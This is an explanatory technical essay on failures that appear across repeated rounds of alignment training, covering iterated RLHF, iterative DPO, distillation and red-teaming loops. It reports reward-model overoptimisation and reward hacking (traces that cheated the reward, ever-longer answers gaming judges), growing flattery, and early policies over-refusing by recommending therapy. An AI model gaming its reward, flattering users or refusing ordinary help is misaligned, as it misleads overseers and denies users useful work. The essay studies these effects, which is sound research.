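# Failure Modes That Appear Only Across Repeated Rounds of Alignment Training

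## Training in rounds and the test for a failure that needs repetition

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. After this pre-training on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), the model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers train it to do these things in a later stage called alignment training. The model writes responses, people or other models judge them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. Developers usually repeat this process with new responses from the updated model.

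A round is one full pass of generating answers, judging them, training on the results, and handing on the new model. Repeating rounds mostly makes models better, which is why it became standard. Its suspected side effects are answers that get longer each round, a narrowing range of phrasings, lost skills, growing flattery, and safety tests that become much less informative because developers have consulted them so often. Some of these would also appear in a single long round, and in those cases repetition is not the cause. To identify the failures that do need repetition, we need a fairly exact account of what each training loop carries from one round to the next, and there are five loops to consider.

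### Iterated RLHF

The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in repeated form. Training treats the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. At the start of a round the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, usually a language model with a new output layer that gives a single number, to score the marked responses higher. The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices:

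$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. A response with a one-point lead has a predicted 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts probability towards the high scorers. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, so developers charge the policy for straying:

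$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from a *reference model*, usually the model it started from. At 5 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this movement.

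The developer chooses what passes to the next round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, divide this choice into three parts. The new reward model can train on only the latest comparisons, on all of them, or on a sample of fixed size. The policy can optimise the latest reward model or some average of all the reward models so far. The policy can start from the original model (a reset start), from the last round's policy (a continued start), or from a blend of weights.

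The reason for a second round is that the reward model learns from one policy's responses but then has to score another's, because training changes the policy. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Anthropic's reward models became less reliable as scores rose, and attributed this to a shortage of high-scoring training examples. A policy already trained for high scores can supply such examples. Roughly every week, Anthropic therefore had crowdworkers interact with its newest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, and trained new policies against those models. Each round trained a new policy instead of continuing to train the old one.

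One thing worried them about this scheme. RLHF tends to lower *policy entropy*, the average uncertainty of the next-token choices:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

The sum is over the vocabulary, and the average is over positions in the policy's own responses. A policy with entropy near zero writes nearly the same response every time for a given prompt, so crowdworkers have little to compare. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this problem by simultaneously deploying snapshots from several rounds and from several points within a run.

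Their best evidence that fresh data helps is a controlled experiment with two policies. The first was trained against a reward model built on about 44,000 comparisons from the early models. The second policy's reward model used a dataset of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the early models, best-of-several sampling, and the repeated loop. All other settings matched, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

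Meta adopted the weekly schedule a year later. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to V5, and more than a million human comparisons. Because a reward model can lose accuracy quickly without examples from the newest policy, Meta had annotators compare the latest version's outputs before each new tuning round. Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling, which draws several answers per prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward score, and fine-tunes the model on it. After that, Meta also ran PPO on the resulting model. Each version restarted from the base model, and through V3 it learned only from its immediate predecessor's samples. Meta dropped that restriction after V3 had trouble with rhyme.

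### Iterative DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without reinforcement learning against a separate reward model. The penalised objective above has a known best policy for any reward, and one can turn the relation around to write the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula it cancels, since both responses answer the same prompt, and what remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs:

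$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. It doesn't keep the preferred response's own probability from falling, so both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected response's falls by a larger factor.

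The iterative version draws new pairs from the current policy in every round. In the *AIPO* pipeline (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the current model writes new prompts modelled on a starting pool, then several candidate answers to each. A fixed ranking model picks the best and worst answers to form the pairs. Training on these pairs produces the model that serves as both generator and reference in the next round.

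Meta combined this method with the older one for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds, with harder prompts as the models improved. In each round, annotators compared responses from two different models, and Meta trained a reward model on every comparison gathered so far. The reward model then chose the best of 10 to 30 samples per prompt, mostly from the previous round's strongest checkpoint. Meta fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the chosen responses together with other data, then applied DPO using mainly the newest comparisons. Its stated reason for favoring recent comparisons is that they are closer to what the current policy writes. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to reproducing online training with open models, makes the same argument about data unlike what the reward model was trained on.

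### Expert iteration and iterated distillation

When a program can check answers, no human judge is needed. Expert iteration samples many solutions, keeps those that pass the check, trains on them and repeats. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) sampled 32 solutions per problem from Google's PaLM 2 models for 7,500 competition mathematics problems, kept at most ten correct solutions to each, and fine-tuned on them. The improved model generated the next batch of solutions, but each round of fine-tuning started again from the original model, so only the solutions carried over from one round to the next.

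Results in this area often use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a 5% chance per try becomes 64% over twenty tries. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@k at large $k$ measures how many it can solve at least occasionally.

Iterated distillation trains each model on the previous model's outputs, which may or may not be filtered. It has become central to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the best outputs of the resulting model, and then reinforcement learning again. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a similar process for agent tasks. When gains from reinforcement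 learning level off, the trained model's responses replace the original starter data, a new model is trained on them, and the tasks get harder. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports four such rounds, with outputs checked for correct answers and filtered for endless repetition. In the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), the reward model determines whether a new answer replaces an old one, and the next round uses prompts that the new starter model solves sometimes but not always.

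Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter model in rounds. The developers collect reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, fine-tune a checkpoint from before that stage on roughly a million of them, and resume reinforcement learning from there. This preserves progress when a run crashes or the base model is replaced, and it lets the developers discard traces that cheated the reward. Restarting from the final checkpoint's traces alone worked less well than using traces from a range of strong checkpoints, perhaps because the latter were more varied. Microsoft AI trains three specialists, for science and mathematics, for agentic coding, and for helpfulness and safety, then distils them into one model and trains it briefly once more. The newsletter Interconnects describes training specialists and merging them as the characteristic recipe of 2026.

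A model can also act as its own teacher. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), a model learns from its own revised answers, and replacing the reviser with the updated model after one epoch brought a further gain of at least 3%. Self-training is less dependable without an outside check. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* found that training its largest model on coding data the model had generated didn't help, and sometimes made it worse, until Meta ran the code and fed back the results.

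### Red-teaming followed by safety training

In the last loop, people or programs attack the model, developers turn the attacks into training data, and the attackers then target the new version. For *Llama 2*, annotators wrote adversarial prompts for the safety comparisons. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of these comparisons, and only the preferred response was safe in another 18%. The developers then trained a separate safety reward model on this data. Microsoft AI gathers harmful prompts from human red teams and automated attacks. It also carries over a set of sensitive but legitimate requests, which the model should answer, from one generation of data to the next.

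That second set guards against policies that learn to refuse instead of help. Some early policies at Anthropic recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, since a flat refusal already scores very well on hostile prompts.

| Loop | Starting weights | Data carried forward | Judge | Prompts | Tests |
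|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | Original model or last policy | Human comparisons, often pooled | Reward model, retrained | New batch each round | Held-out comparisons from each batch |
| Iterative DPO | Pre-trained or latest model | Mostly the newest pairs | Fixed ranker, or people plus a retrained reward model | New, from people or the model itself | Fixed benchmarks |
| Expert iteration | Original model, in some versions the last one | Correct solutions | Answer key or unit tests | Same problems | Fixed test split |
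| Iterated distillation | Often an earlier checkpoint | Last model's outputs | Verifier, reward model or none | Re-sorted by difficulty, or harder | Fixed benchmarks |
| Red-teaming and safety training | Varies | Attacks and borderline requests | Safety reward model or AI judge | Old attacks plus new ones | Safety benchmarks and fresh attacks |

### Rounds and the steps inside them

A reinforcement learning run contains a smaller loop in which the policy generates responses, the judge scores them, and training updates the weights before the policy generates more. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps each. The PPO runs for *Llama 2* took 200 to 400 iterations. After every five gradient steps, Microsoft AI updates the weights of the model copy that generates responses, in runs of thousands of steps.

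None of those steps is a round, because within a run the reward model and the reference usually stay fixed and nobody intervenes in the data. Between rounds, developers retrain the judge, choose a starting point, filter outputs, add prompts and pick the best candidate, and each of these can introduce a fault or remove one. The distinction is less clear when rounds are short, and Shen and colleagues note that frequent updates bring iterative DPO close to online reinforcement learning. Still, much of the evidence on overoptimisation and entropy collapse comes from single runs, so it shows what one round can do to a model but not whether the next round will add to the damage or repair it.

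### The matched single-round test

A failure needs repetition only if it does not appear in a single round with the same total data and optimisation. Suppose a chain has $T$ rounds, each with $P$ training pairs and $S$ gradient steps. The control starts from the same model and trains for one round of $TS$ steps on $TP$ pairs, all sampled from that starting model, with the same loss and penalty. If the control fails in the same way, the amount of training was enough to cause the failure.

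A chain can differ from its control through *accumulation*, in which many slight shifts in the same direction add up. Shifts also add up within a single long round, so the boundary between rounds has to matter, usually because of the reference model. A fixed reference keeps one long run within a limited distance of a single model, while a chain that adopts each new model as its reference can move that distance again in every round. If each round restarts from the same initial weights, shifts can't accumulate in the weights, but they can still accumulate in the data and the judge.

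The second route is *feedback*, in which the outputs of one round alter the training signal of the next. Suppose a policy starts putting everything in bullet points. Both responses in each new pair then have bullets, so the next reward model gets no evidence about whether people like them. The control cannot reproduce this because all its pairs come from the starting model.

*Selection* requires no change in the training. Developers train many candidates, run the same tests on each and keep the one that passes. As with pass@k, the chance of at least one pass rises with the number of tries. If a flawed model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who trains and tests once runs only that 5% risk. With twenty independent tries, the chance that at least one flawed version passes is 64%. Successive versions of one model are not independent, so the true figure will differ.

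"The same total data" can mean two things. The control above matches the amount of data and removes feedback. A different control trains a single round on the data that the chain produced, which keeps the products of feedback and removes only the sequence of training. *ABot-ER* (2026), which reports on a model for robot perception and planning rather than on alignment, comes close to this second control. One post-training run on the final corpus matched the six-round model's mean over twelve benchmarks with a fifth of the accumulated training. On that measure, the benefit of the rounds came from the corpus they built. However, a mean can hide a loss on an individual benchmark, and the two models received very different amounts of optimisation.

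Researchers have mostly used controls of the first kind to measure gains. Singh and colleagues trained a model for a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, and it scored 40.3% on the mathematics test, against 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Repetition did slightly better on those figures, but they did not repeat the runs to measure the noise. Shen and colleagues held $T \times P$ constant and found that more rounds with fewer pairs each gave higher and steadier scores, though shrinking the rounds further added little once they were very small.

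There is less evidence about faults, and some familiar ones, in their basic form, don't need repeated rounds. Bai and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model built on half their data and scored it with another built on the other half. The two scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples, within a single run, so overfitting to a reward model does not need a second round. Answers can also get longer in a single round. When Shen and colleagues ran one round of DPO on the model's own responses instead of other models' responses, using the same ranking model, answers on one benchmark averaged 2,198 characters instead of 1,623. They report that further rounds made this worse, but those rounds also added training steps, and they don't give lengths for a single round with the same total number of steps.

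Singh and colleagues' coding results are just as ambiguous. With a training set of 2,342 problems, test performance fell in the second round while training performance kept rising. They suspect overfitting to the small training set, but one long round might cause the same overfitting, and their single-round control covered only the mathematics problems.

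## How small updates add up when each round starts from the last

When each round's new model becomes the reference for the next, the KL penalty starts again from zero, so a series of small updates can add up to a large change from the original model. We can calculate the size of that change for an idealised version of training.

### The ideal update

Take a single prompt. Multiply each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

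$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the penalised objective from RLHF gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO from the same formula.

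Now let the new policy serve as the next reference while the reward stays the same. The second round multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, and after $K$ rounds

$$\pi_K(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{K r(y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/K)}$$

In the ideal case, $K$ rounds that each use the previous round's model as the reference give the same result as a single round with the penalty divided by $K$. Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ are equivalent to one round at 0.05. If the reference stays fixed at the original model, the ideal result is the same after one round as after a hundred, and extra rounds can only bring imperfect training closer to it. The formula for the ideal result does not include the starting weights, so starting each round from the last round's weights does no harm by itself in the ideal case, and the drift comes from the moving reference.

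Suppose 1% of a policy's answers to some prompt contain an invented citation. The answers are otherwise equally good, but the reward model scores the flawed ones one point too high, and $\beta$ is 1. Each round multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by $e$, about 2.7. Over five rounds, the share of flawed answers rises to 2.7%, 6.9%, 17%, 36% and then 60%. If every round used the original policy as its reference, the share would stay at 2.7% after the first round.

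Rewards often change between rounds, in which case the exponent contains the sum of every round's reward. An error shared by all the rewards grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Independent errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Over 25 rounds, a shared error of one point adds up to 25 points, while independent errors of about one point add up to roughly five. Iterative DPO often uses the same ranking model in every round, so all of that model's biases are shared errors.

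Repeated updates can have undesirable results even when preferences are measured accurately. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse a method related to DPO in which a response's reward is its chance of beating another sampled response. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the policy starts by giving each half the time. A's expected win rate is then 0.1 higher than B's, whatever the mix of answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, one round raises A's share to 73% and five rounds raise it to 99%, although 40% of people still prefer B. Chen, He and colleagues prove that using the updated policy for both sampling and the reference can collapse entropy when preferences follow a consistent ranking. When preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy can oscillate indefinitely. Both problems arise when updates are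 large and most samples come from the current policy. The paper also identifies settings that guarantee convergence and reports similar behaviour in DPO.

### What the KL of each round leaves out

In the citation example, a developer who tracks the KL divergence between each new policy and its predecessor would see little cause for alarm. The divergences for the five rounds are about 0.01, 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.12 nats, which sum to 0.31, but the final policy is 2.1 nats from the original. The overall divergence exceeds the sum because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Five equal steps in one direction therefore produce about 25 times the divergence of one step.

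The extra rounds contributed only a weaker penalty, which the developer could have chosen at the start. One round with $\beta$ at 0.2 would also bring the flaw to 60%. In the matched single-round test, the control uses all the data in one round with the same penalty, which would leave the flaw at 2.7%, so the failure seems to need repetition. To recognise that it comes from stronger optimisation, one has to measure the distance from the original model and compare the chain with a single run that has moved equally far.

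The same reasoning suggests why a chain of training rounds might improve a model before making it worse. According to Xiao and colleagues, a smaller KL penalty generally improves DPO, but a very small one makes the model assign extreme probabilities to a few tokens and perform much worse. Since a moving reference lowers the effective penalty every round, a chain could pass from the helpful range into the harmful one without anyone changing a setting.

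Unlike the ideal case, real training may have no finite optimum. If the ranker always prefers the same response in a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy widens the gap between the two. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on $\beta$. The formula gives the direction of drift and a reason it grows, but it can't predict the round in which a given model will fail.

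### Longer answers by the third round

The best-documented shared error is a preference for length. Human and automatic judges tend to favour longer answers somewhat, and a ranker with that bias applies it in every round.

Answers also grow longer in a single round. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human comparisons. The preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 in dialogue, and 37.9 against 35.2 in summaries), but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average. They tested penalties $\beta$ of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and smaller values gave longer answers. This fits the idea that rounds with a moving reference act like a smaller $\beta$.

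Repetition can take this growth much further. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) ran three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. A fixed 34-billion-parameter reward model labelled the response pairs, and each new policy became both the starting point and the reference for the next round. The resulting models were tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares each of 805 answers with one from GPT-4. The benchmark's *length-controlled win rate* adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

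By the third round of ordinary iterative DPO, answers averaged about 5,600 characters, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4, and contained meaningless repetition. The raw win rate had risen quickly, but Liu and colleagues report a length-controlled rate of 12%, below the starting model's 17.7%. Their results table gives 45.5% for iterative DPO, and they do not explain the difference. The evidence that answers grew longer is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much quality fell.

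Training for extra epochs on the first round's data brought no significant gain. This comparison separates the effect of fresh data from that of extra training steps, but it is not a matched control, because the first round's pairs came from an existing dataset rather than from the starting model, and the chain of rounds used more pairs in total.

Shen and colleagues found that more rounds improved scores but also lengthened answers, and they attribute the added length partly to the similarity of the model's own responses. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the preferred and rejected responses in self-generated pairs had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for pairs written by other models. The policy also gave both responses in a self-generated pair nearly the same probability. A ranker has trouble ordering such pairs, and Shen and colleagues suspect that forcing the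 policy to separate them produces gradients that are too large. They have not isolated this cause, but it would explain why length matters more in later rounds, since a small bias decides more comparisons when the real differences in quality are small.

### Third-round declines

Other chains got worse in the third round after improving in the second. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness data. After each round, a reward model ranked new responses from the current policy, and they randomly swapped 10% of the labels to imitate annotation errors. The length-controlled win rate against a small GPT-4.1 model peaked at 28.7% in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. Against the model before DPO, the raw win rate fell less, from 61.5% to 59.7%. On prompts from a different dataset, it fell from 57.4% to 51.1%.

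Fu and Xue's explanation is that each reference model inherits mistakes from noisy labels and passes them on. Their experiments with other noise levels show that labels matter a great deal:

| Labels swapped | Win rate, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

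Most of this agrees with the calculation. With half the labels swapped, there is no consistent signal, and the policy hardly improves or worsens. With 70% swapped, most labels are wrong in every round, so the rounds share an error, and the win rate falls steadily.

The 10% and 30% rows are harder to explain. Random swaps differ between rounds and should partly cancel, so the calculation predicts slower progress rather than a decline. The decline also does not look like ordinary overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls. The reward model that ranked the pairs also scored the final answers, and at 10% noise the average score it gave fell from 0.621 to 0.589 in the third round. Overfitting to individual mislabelled pairs is one possible cause, though Fu and Xue did not test it separately.

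*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents DICE, a method that uses the policy to judge its own answers. A DPO-trained policy contains an implicit reward, which is the log ratio of its probabilities to those of its reference. In each round, the policy generates 16 answers per prompt, and DICE uses this reward to pick the best and worst. It then trains on that pair with DPO, using the latest policy as the new reference. In the ideal case, each round's reward is the change that the previous round made to the policy, so without additions to the method, every round would repeat the same step, including its errors. DICE adds a correction for length and mixes in older comparisons that GPT-4 had labelled.

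| Starting model | Before DICE | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The raw win rates also dropped in the third round, so longer answers can't be the whole explanation. Both starting models had already been trained with DPO on the dataset that supplied the older comparisons, so DICE's third round was their fourth round of DPO overall.

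In one baseline, Chen, Liu and colleagues trained for two rounds on the older comparisons alone, once with a fixed reference and once with an updated one. In the second round, Zephyr's score fell from 13.4% to 5.0% with the fixed reference and to 4.6% with the updated one. The Llama model's score rose slightly in both cases. For Zephyr, reusing old data was evidently enough to cause this drop, whether or not the reference was updated.

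### When the prompts run out

Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that their third-round decline came instead from using the same prompts in every round. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how reusing prompts can stall training on mathematics. Their method samples several solutions to a problem, treats the most common answer as correct, and pairs solutions that reach it with solutions that do not. A problem is useful only if the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes gets it wrong.

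If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the labels are accurate, the chance that ten samples include a usable pair, meaning one success and one failure, is $1 - p^{10} - (1-p)^{10}$. This is 99.8% when $p$ is 0.5, but 40% at 0.95 and under 10% at 0.99. It is also under 10% for very hard problems that the model solves 1% of the time. As the model improves, problems of medium difficulty become easy, while the hardest ones still yield no correct solution to learn from.

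Jiao and colleagues compared chains of training rounds with and without new problems. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on about 160,000 new problems in each of five rounds, and its score on the MATH benchmark of competition problems rose every time, from 55.9% after the first round to 57.8% after the fifth. They trained Mathstral 7B on the same 300,000 problems in each round, and it scored 67.8%, 68.6% and 68.2% in successive rounds.

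This is weaker evidence for fresh prompts than it looks, because the two chains used different models and different problem sets, and a fall of 0.4 points is small enough to be noise. A plateau could also come from the labels. In related coding experiments, the share of valid test cases among those the model wrote rose from 62.7% to 66.8% and then stopped rising, so the feedback had stopped improving as well.

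Prompt exhaustion in this form also doesn't fit DICE's results. When a checker finds no useful pairs, training has nothing to learn from and the score should level off, but DICE lost about seven points. Exhausted prompts could still contribute to such a decline, because DICE always picks a best and a worst answer out of sixteen, even if all sixteen are about equally good, so it never runs out of pairs. On familiar prompts, those choices may increasingly reflect flaws in the reward, and training on them would add to the accumulated errors. A test would need two chains with the same starting model and judge, one with new prompts each round and one without. Chen, Liu and colleagues propose varying the prompts but did not run this comparison.

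### Length penalties

The most direct remedy for long answers is to charge for length. If training subtracts $\alpha$ for every token, the ideal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. In DPO, the corresponding change adds $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ inside the sigmoid. A pair whose preferred answer is much longer then has less influence on training, and a pair whose preferred answer is shorter has more.

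Park and colleagues found that a length penalty removes much of the connection between how far a model moves from the reference model and how long its answers are. Models with a length penalty and a weak KL penalty wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with a strong KL penalty, but they moved further from the reference. Their gain in win rate was close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

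The penalty also works over several rounds. Liu and colleagues introduced it in the second round, once answers had reached about 2,000 characters. Average length then stayed between 1,900 and 2,100 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose over the three rounds from 29.4% to 42.1% and then 50.5%. Accuracy on a grade-school math benchmark still fell from 73.7% to 65.8% despite the penalty.

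A constant length penalty has to be about the right size, because any error in it also accumulates over rounds. If the reward overvalues each extra token by $c$ and the penalty subtracts $\alpha$ per token, every round adds a bias of $c-\alpha$, so too large an $\alpha$ makes answers shrink round after round. Chen, Liu and colleagues choose the penalty so that preferred and rejected answers have about the same average length. In their first round on Zephyr, this cut the average difference from 1,031 characters to almost nothing. In a test without the older comparisons, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%. Doubling the penalty cut answers to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4%.

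Shen and colleagues instead increase the weight of the reference model's own preferences in the DPO loss. Long responses usually have lower total probability, so this works partly like a length penalty. They also add a term that keeps the preferred response likely. On Llama 3 8B, their method reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% with answers averaging 1,977 characters. A competing iterative method reached 38.8% with 2,066 characters. On an older Mistral model, answers from Shen and colleagues' method still averaged 2,423 characters.

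Their change may reduce the variety of responses, which win rates do not measure. If the reference's log probabilities get a weight of $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now the strength of this adjustment, the ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1+\alpha}\,e^{r/\beta}$. This concentrates probability on responses that were already likely, and updating the reference each round would compound the effect. The extra term for preferred responses may change this, but variety would be worth measuring alongside length.

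### Choosing the reference model

Length penalties deal with one known bias. A better choice of reference can slow the growth of errors nobody has identified. Applied to the citation example, the ideal calculation gives these shares of flawed answers:

| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last round's model | 2.7% | 6.9% | 17% | 36% | 60% |
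| Average of all models so far | 2.7% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Even blend of original and last | 2.7% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Original model | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The two middle rows average log probabilities. Developers normally average weights instead, which has a similar effect only when the models are close together. Averaging all past models slows the drift but doesn't limit it, because the exponent grows as $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$, which has no upper bound. Blending evenly with the original model keeps the total effect from exceeding that of two ordinary rounds.

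Fu and Xue tested merged references. In the third round, the length-controlled win rate of ordinary iterative DPO fell to 23.4%, while a reference that averaged the weights of past models gave 31.6%. Learning how much each past model should contribute raised the rate to 38.8%. To do this, Fu and Xue froze the past models and searched for the mixture that best separated preferred from rejected responses, with a bonus for spreading weight across the models. Without that bonus, the mixture tended to collapse onto a single model and lost most of its advantage.

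Restraining the updates can't be the only reason merging works, because merging with learned weights also raised the third-round win rate from 63.9% to 70.8% when no labels were swapped and ordinary iterative DPO was still improving. With 70% of the labels swapped, the win rate fell in every round even with merging.

Xiao and colleagues describe another method, TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, either by moving it part of the way towards the policy or by replacing it at intervals. They credit it with avoiding overoptimisation. In the ideal calculation, however, partial updates slow the growth of a persistent error but don't stop it. If each update moves the reference a tenth of the way, the error grows a tenth as fast.

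Fixing the reference at the original model prevents this kind of accumulation, as does resetting both the weights and the reference. Iterated RLHF can use the same protection. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that in iterative DPO, personality traits grew when each round continued from the last model, but not when each round restarted from the initial model.

A fixed reference also limits useful changes. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), a study of models that process images, describes this problem for training that gets harder in stages. Late in training, the preferred response may be one that the original model would almost never write. Once the policy gives it even a modest probability, the ratio to the reference is very large, the DPO loss is close to zero, and learning nearly stops. The strength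 of the gradient on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin inside the DPO loss. At the start of a round $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5, and it falls to about 0.05 once the margin reaches 3. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets the margin to zero and restores the gradient, so the policy keeps learning from the harder examples and also from any error that the new labels share with the old ones.

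## Reward models retrained on the policy's own outputs

A fixed ranking model makes the same errors every round, and a moving reference lets their effects add up. Retraining the reward model on comparisons of the policy's newest responses could stop this. If the policy has started inventing citations, people can mark down the responses that contain them, and the next reward model will score such responses lower. Retraining fails if the new reward model learns too little from the new comparisons, or if the policy has already changed too much to recover.

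### Overoptimising a fixed reward model

Retraining is meant to solve a problem that appears within a single round. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell.

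For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fits the gold reward:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $a$ measures the gain per unit of distance, and $b$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The gold reward peaks at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $b\,d^*$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, for example, it peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 nats and falls back to zero at about 150.

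Gao and colleagues varied the proxies from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and found that larger ones had a smaller $b$. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold reward than one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher gold reward. A KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward.

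Random noise in the proxy wastes some of the optimisation, but on its own it would only slow the rise in gold reward. Gold reward falls mostly because of extrapolation. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and training then pushes the policy towards answers longer than any in the data, where that pattern no longer holds. New comparisons of the current policy's responses address this extrapolation error directly.

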